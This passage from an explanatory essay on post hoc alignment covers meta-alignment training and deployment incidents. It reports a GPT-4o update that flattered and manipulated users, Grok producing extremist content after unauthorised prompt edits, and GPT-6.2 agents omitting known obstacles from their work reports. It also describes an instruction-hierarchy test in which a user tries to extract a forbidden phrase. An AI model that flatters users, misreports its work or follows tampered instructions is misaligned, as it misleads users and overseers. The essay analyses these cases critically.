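Fine-tuning can also damage abilities it was not meant to change. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models predict what people do in psychology experiments. The paper calls this behavioural alignment, which differs from alignment in safety research. A model that accurately predicts human mistakes is well aligned in this sense, though it may be a poor assistant.

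The Psych-201 dataset contains almost 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants. Each model reads the transcript of an experiment and is scored on how much probability it gave to each response the participant made. Pretrained models nearly always did better than their fine-tuned versions, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for versions trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason.

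These effects are small but seem to be growing. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the pretrained models improved. A likely reason is that developers train models to give correct answers, while people often give wrong ones. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and other characteristics made almost no difference to the gap.

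Whether changing the weights is harmful depends on the goal of the training. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it hadn't seen. Guiding a frozen model towards correct answers might make its output just as unlike human behaviour, though Binz and colleagues didn't test this. But researchers can switch the guidance off and recover the original predictions, so those who want both an assistant and a simulated participant may prefer to keep a pretrained model frozen and guide it only when it acts as the assistant.

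### Training a model for later adjustment

Training and post hoc alignment can also be designed to work together. If a user will pick the best of several answers, the model should offer answers that differ in useful ways. Conventional training on an average of several rewards can instead teach the model to give one compromise answer that no user likes much.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, propose training for the reward that each user gets after the selection. Their objective is

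$$\max_{\pi}\; g\big(R_1[\pi], \ldots, R_m[\pi]\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad R_i[\pi] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim T_i[\pi]}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

Here r_i is the reward for goal i, and T_i[π] is the distribution of answers that a post hoc method such as best-of-N produces when it selects for that goal. The function g combines the results, for instance by averaging them or taking the worst. If T_i left π unchanged and g were an average, this would be ordinary RLHF with several rewards.

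In an illustrative example, each answer is a number y between 0 and 1. One user wants 0 and has the reward 1 − y², while the other wants 1 and has the reward 1 − (1 − y)². Without the KL penalty, conventional training on the average of the two rewards produces a model that always answers 0.5. Training for best-of-2 produces a model that spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1, and training for best-of-4 moves more of them towards 0 and 1. The table shows the average reward, which is the same for both users.

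| Model | One answer | Best of N, chosen for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Trained for best-of-2 | 0.67 | 0.83 (N = 2) |
| Trained for best-of-4 | 0.58 | 0.95 (N = 4) |

The conventional model gains nothing from selection because all its answers are the same. The other two models gain a lot, but their single answers are worse than the conventional model's, and the gap grows with the number of samples they were trained for.

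The objective needs a new training algorithm because the value of an answer depends on what else the model tends to write. Takakura and colleagues adapt GRPO, which draws a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. They replace each answer's reward with an estimate of how much the result of the selection would improve if that answer became slightly more likely. Under best-of-N, an extra point of reward is then multiplied by N·Cᴺ⁻¹, where C is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. With N = 4, the multiplier is 4 for an answer at the top and 0.5 for one in the middle. They prove that an idealised version of the algorithm converges to the best distribution for objectives of the best-of-N type.

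In one experiment, Mistral 7B Instruct learned from two rewards, one for short answers and one for long ones. With ordinary GRPO it learned to write medium-length answers, while with the new method it learned to write both short and long ones. In a more realistic experiment, Alpaca 7B learned from rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and larger reward models graded the results. With best-of-4 selection, the new method gave better trade-offs between the two goals than conventional training did, but without selection it had no advantage.

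Both experiments tested the model only on goals it had trained for. More varied answers might help with an unforeseen goal, but only if they happen to vary in a way that matters for that goal. The method also suits some pairs of goals better than others. If a model trained on short and long answers gives a user one answer without selection, the user may find it too long. With helpfulness and harmlessness, the unselected answer may be one that only a user indifferent to harm would choose, so an operator would have to keep selection on.

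## Records of deployed systems changed without retraining

Most experiments on post hoc alignment use small models and prepared test questions. Companies also change how finished models behave while people are using them, and sometimes explain afterwards what they did. These accounts cover far more users than any experiment, but readers can rarely tell from them what would have happened without the change, because a company fixing a fault usually changes the system for everyone at once. The accounts may also be biased, since the companies have reputations to protect.

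### OpenAI's repair of a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

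The fault came from training. Each update to GPT-4o involved new post-training on a mix of reward signals, and this one added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday it had decided that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

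Only the prompt change was post hoc alignment in the strict sense. Going back to the earlier model also required no training, but it gave users a different set of weights, and OpenAI could do it only because it had a suitable older model. The prompt change was a stopgap that OpenAI released on the same day it recognised the problem.

It is unclear how well the prompt edit worked. OpenAI published no measurements of flattery before and after it, and its release process had no sycophancy test that could have provided them. OpenAI began restoring the old model the next day, so any improvement users noticed could have come from either change. Replacing the model suggests that the edit wasn't enough, although OpenAI may have intended it to be temporary from the start.

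A control group might not have settled the matter. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new model while others kept the old one, and the new model did well. But such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model on those same ratings. The ARGS experiments had the same weakness, because one reward model both guided the answers and graded them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

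OpenAI has since made behavioural problems such as sycophancy a reason to block a launch, and it planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give early feedback. These reforms concern new models. OpenAI's list of reforms doesn't mention edits to the system prompt, which can also change behaviour for all users.

### Two faults in Grok's instructions

Training caused the GPT-4o fault, and a prompt helped contain it. The fault in Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers people publicly on the social network X, came from its instructions.

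According to xAI's explanation of the first incident, reproduced by the technology news site VentureBeat, somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as why business software is hard to replace. The fault lasted several hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

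xAI said that the edit had circumvented its existing review process. It promised further checks on prompt changes, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It did not name the person responsible or explain how the edit got past review. Grok generated replies blaming a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no special knowledge of what happened inside the company that runs it. xAI had already had a warning. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that in February 2025 one of the company's co-founders had blamed an employee for another unapproved prompt change.

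Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of the second incident. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code that feeds into Grok reactivated old, discarded instructions. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The instructions had been active for 16 hours when xAI disabled the bot, so the shutdown came at around 3 p.m. Staff had noticed the posts that morning, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after they knew of the problem.

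xAI then looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three passages. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to match whatever people had already written in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

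Ablation is the closest either Grok case comes to a controlled experiment, because engineers can give the same model the same posts with and without a particular line. But xAI's statement doesn't report how often each version produced hateful replies. Ablation also can't rule out that the model itself contributed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that he wasn't surprised, given that developers initially train language models on unfiltered online text. According to CBS News, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Both explanations are compatible with xAI's. The same three lines might have done little harm in a model with stronger safety training, so the instructions probably triggered a tendency that training had left in place.

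Such lines would be hard to catch by reading them. An instruction to match the other person's tone could come from any customer service guide, and it becomes dangerous only when that person is posting hate speech. A reviewer would need to run the prompt against hostile threads to discover the problem.

In March 2026, after the repairs, X was again investigating racist and offensive posts by Grok, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), though these posts may have had a different cause.

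### A policy that the classifier reads

OpenAI uses post hoc methods more deliberately in its safety classifiers. A conventional classifier learns to recognise harmful text from thousands of labelled examples. It is never given the policy that the labellers followed, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies to the content, and return a verdict. For example, a video game forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, and a shop could write one on fake reviews. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

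This approach still requires training. OpenAI fine-tuned both models for the task, and it trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool they are based on, to reproduce the judgments of human experts. The training teaches a model to apply policies in general, so the operator can change the particular policy later. Khanov and colleagues hoped for similar flexibility from a replaceable reward model, and OpenAI relies on it in practice.

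OpenAI reports that Safety Reasoner lets it update policies in production faster than it could by retraining a classifier. The company often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. For image generation and the video generator Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones. For text on biology and self-harm, it examines only the material that small, fast classifiers pick out as relevant. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computation.

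The technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gives results on three tests.

| Model | Several policies at once (% fully correct) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1, %) | ToxicChat (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
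| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the harmful items and raises few false alarms. The first column counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right, so its scores look low. A model with an independent 86% chance of being right on each of five policies would score 47%. The gap between the second row and the last comes from the extra training, which improved results most when the model had to apply several policies together.

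OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than one that takes the policy as input. An operator with a stable policy and plenty of data may therefore prefer the label-trained classifier, while the policy-based one suits risks that change quickly or have few examples. To save users from waiting, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner while the answer is being produced and intervenes if it finds something unsafe. Some users presumably see part of an unsafe answer before that happens.

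All three tests measure whether the labels are correct. A comparison with safety training would instead require measuring how many harmful answers reach users with Safety Reasoner on and with it off.

### Instructions against an agent's omissions

In November 2026 OpenAI used written instructions to deal with a fault it had found in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol before release. The instructions were for Codex, an agent that edits files, runs programs and then reports on its work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's summary of the safety tests, in which both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". An agent might, for instance, leave out that a file it needed was missing, which matters a good deal to someone who leaves it alone for hours and reads only the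 final report.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that instructions added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. This case allows a better comparison than the repair of GPT-4o did, because OpenAI has a test for the fault. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what it calls "Blocker Deception". Running a test of this kind on the same model with and without the new instructions would isolate their effect. Because the test uses prepared tasks, the rate of omissions in customers' projects could be higher or lower.

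Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a headline that Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, and rightly objects that this means little without a baseline. An increase from 1% to 2% would be a nuisance, but one from 20% to 40% would make the agent's reports nearly useless.

The instructions are part of Codex, not the model. OpenAI also sells access to GPT-6.2 through an API, and a developer building a rival coding agent on it presumably has to write similar instructions. The same weights could therefore produce fuller reports in one product than in another.

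Instructions can also become outdated when the underlying model changes. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that the new model writes more concisely by default, and that OpenAI suggests revisiting old prompts that ask for concise answers. An instruction that corrects one model can be too strong for the next, much as ARGS needed different reward weights for different model families. An old instruction to be brief might even encourage Astra to leave out obstacles, though this is only a guess. Operators who use both kinds of instruction have reason to test them together.

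### Speed, review and permission

A system prompt is text stored on the operator's servers and supplied to the model at the start of every conversation. OpenAI could therefore respond on a Sunday night without waiting for a new model, and a single edit made overnight in California could change what Grok posted across X.

A trial on a small share of users limits the damage from a bad edit but also makes it harder to notice. Suppose a service answers a million requests an hour, and a bad instruction spoils one answer in 10,000. At full scale, that makes 1,600 bad answers in 16 hours. A trial on 1% of the traffic would produce only 16, but they would appear once an hour instead of 100 times, so staff or automatic checks could easily miss them. Sending every repair through the same trial would also lose the speed that makes prompts useful in an emergency.

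A reasonable compromise is to let staff restore the last approved configuration immediately, but require review and a trial for anything new. "Last approved" has to mean the complete set-up that was running safely before the change. Grok's fault in July came from old instructions returning to a system that had since changed, so instructions aren't necessarily safe just because they are old.

Mistakes made in training can also reach users quickly. The flattering GPT-4o reached everyone within about a day, after passing evaluations, expert testing and a trial on real users. Retraining and prompt edits differ more in how many people and checks a change has to get past. A new model requires data, computation and a team, while one person with the right access can edit a prompt. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but someone bypassed it.

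What a model is permitted to do also depends on whose instructions it obeys. The company running the model, the developer building a product on it and the person typing may give it conflicting instructions. OpenAI trains its models to put system messages above developers' messages, and developers' messages above users'. The technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard includes a test in which the system message forbids the phrase "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and the user tries to get the model to write it anyway. gpt-oss-120b resisted in 78% of cases and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in 51%. OpenAI doesn't recommend the safeguard models for chat, and all of these models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. But models learn the ranking of instructions in training, so a rule in the system prompt holds only as well as the model has been trained to put it above the user's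 request.

xAI published its prompts after the May incident and still lists them in a public GitHub repository. When xAI explained the July incident, software developer Simon Willison checked the repository's history and found that none of the published prompts contained the line xAI had blamed, about telling it like it is. Willison called the manual publishing process inadequate and suggested that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

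xAI's own explanation suggests how such a gap can arise. The old instructions came in through other code, so a review or a log that covered only the prompt file would have missed them. A useful log would record the full text that reaches the model, along with who changed it and when. Outsiders would still have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

### Models that come without the layer

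Downloading an open-weight model does not include the company's system prompt, classifiers or monitoring staff. xAI, for example, publishes the weights of an early model, Grok-1, in one GitHub repository and the prompts for its chatbots in another. The unauthorised prompt edit of May 2025 did not affect private copies of Grok-1, but people running those copies also had no monitoring team.

Developers can rebuild part of the missing layer of safeguards by using gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, to check another model's answers. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) adds ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. These policies make safeguards quicker to add, but developers can still choose not to add them, and OpenAI can't send corrections to copies on other people's computers.

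OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to classify content, but it also tested the model as a chatbot because anyone can use an open model that way. On a set of difficult conversations involving intent to self-harm, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b avoided unsafe answers 86% of the time, compared with 95% for gpt-oss-120b. The safeguard model did somewhat better than gpt-oss-120b on personal data. A model that a company fine-tunes as a safeguard can therefore be less safe in another role, where there may be no other safeguard in place.

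### What companies use in place of reward guidance

OpenAI edited prompts, restored an older model and checked outputs against written policies, while xAI changed prompts and the code around them. None of these changes used reward-guided decoding or best-of-N, the post hoc methods that researchers have studied most. The closest is in Sora 2, where Safety Reasoner evaluates unfinished output, as the reward model does in ARGS, but uses the result to block the output rather than to choose a better continuation.

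Lower computation probably explains part of the preference. If safety reasoning takes 16% of the total computation, it adds about 19% to the rest, far less than GenARM or best-of-16 add when the reward model is as large as the base model. A written policy is also easier to discuss, correct and defend in public than a reward model's scores. However, companies don't publish everything about how their products generate answers, and some may select among several drafts.
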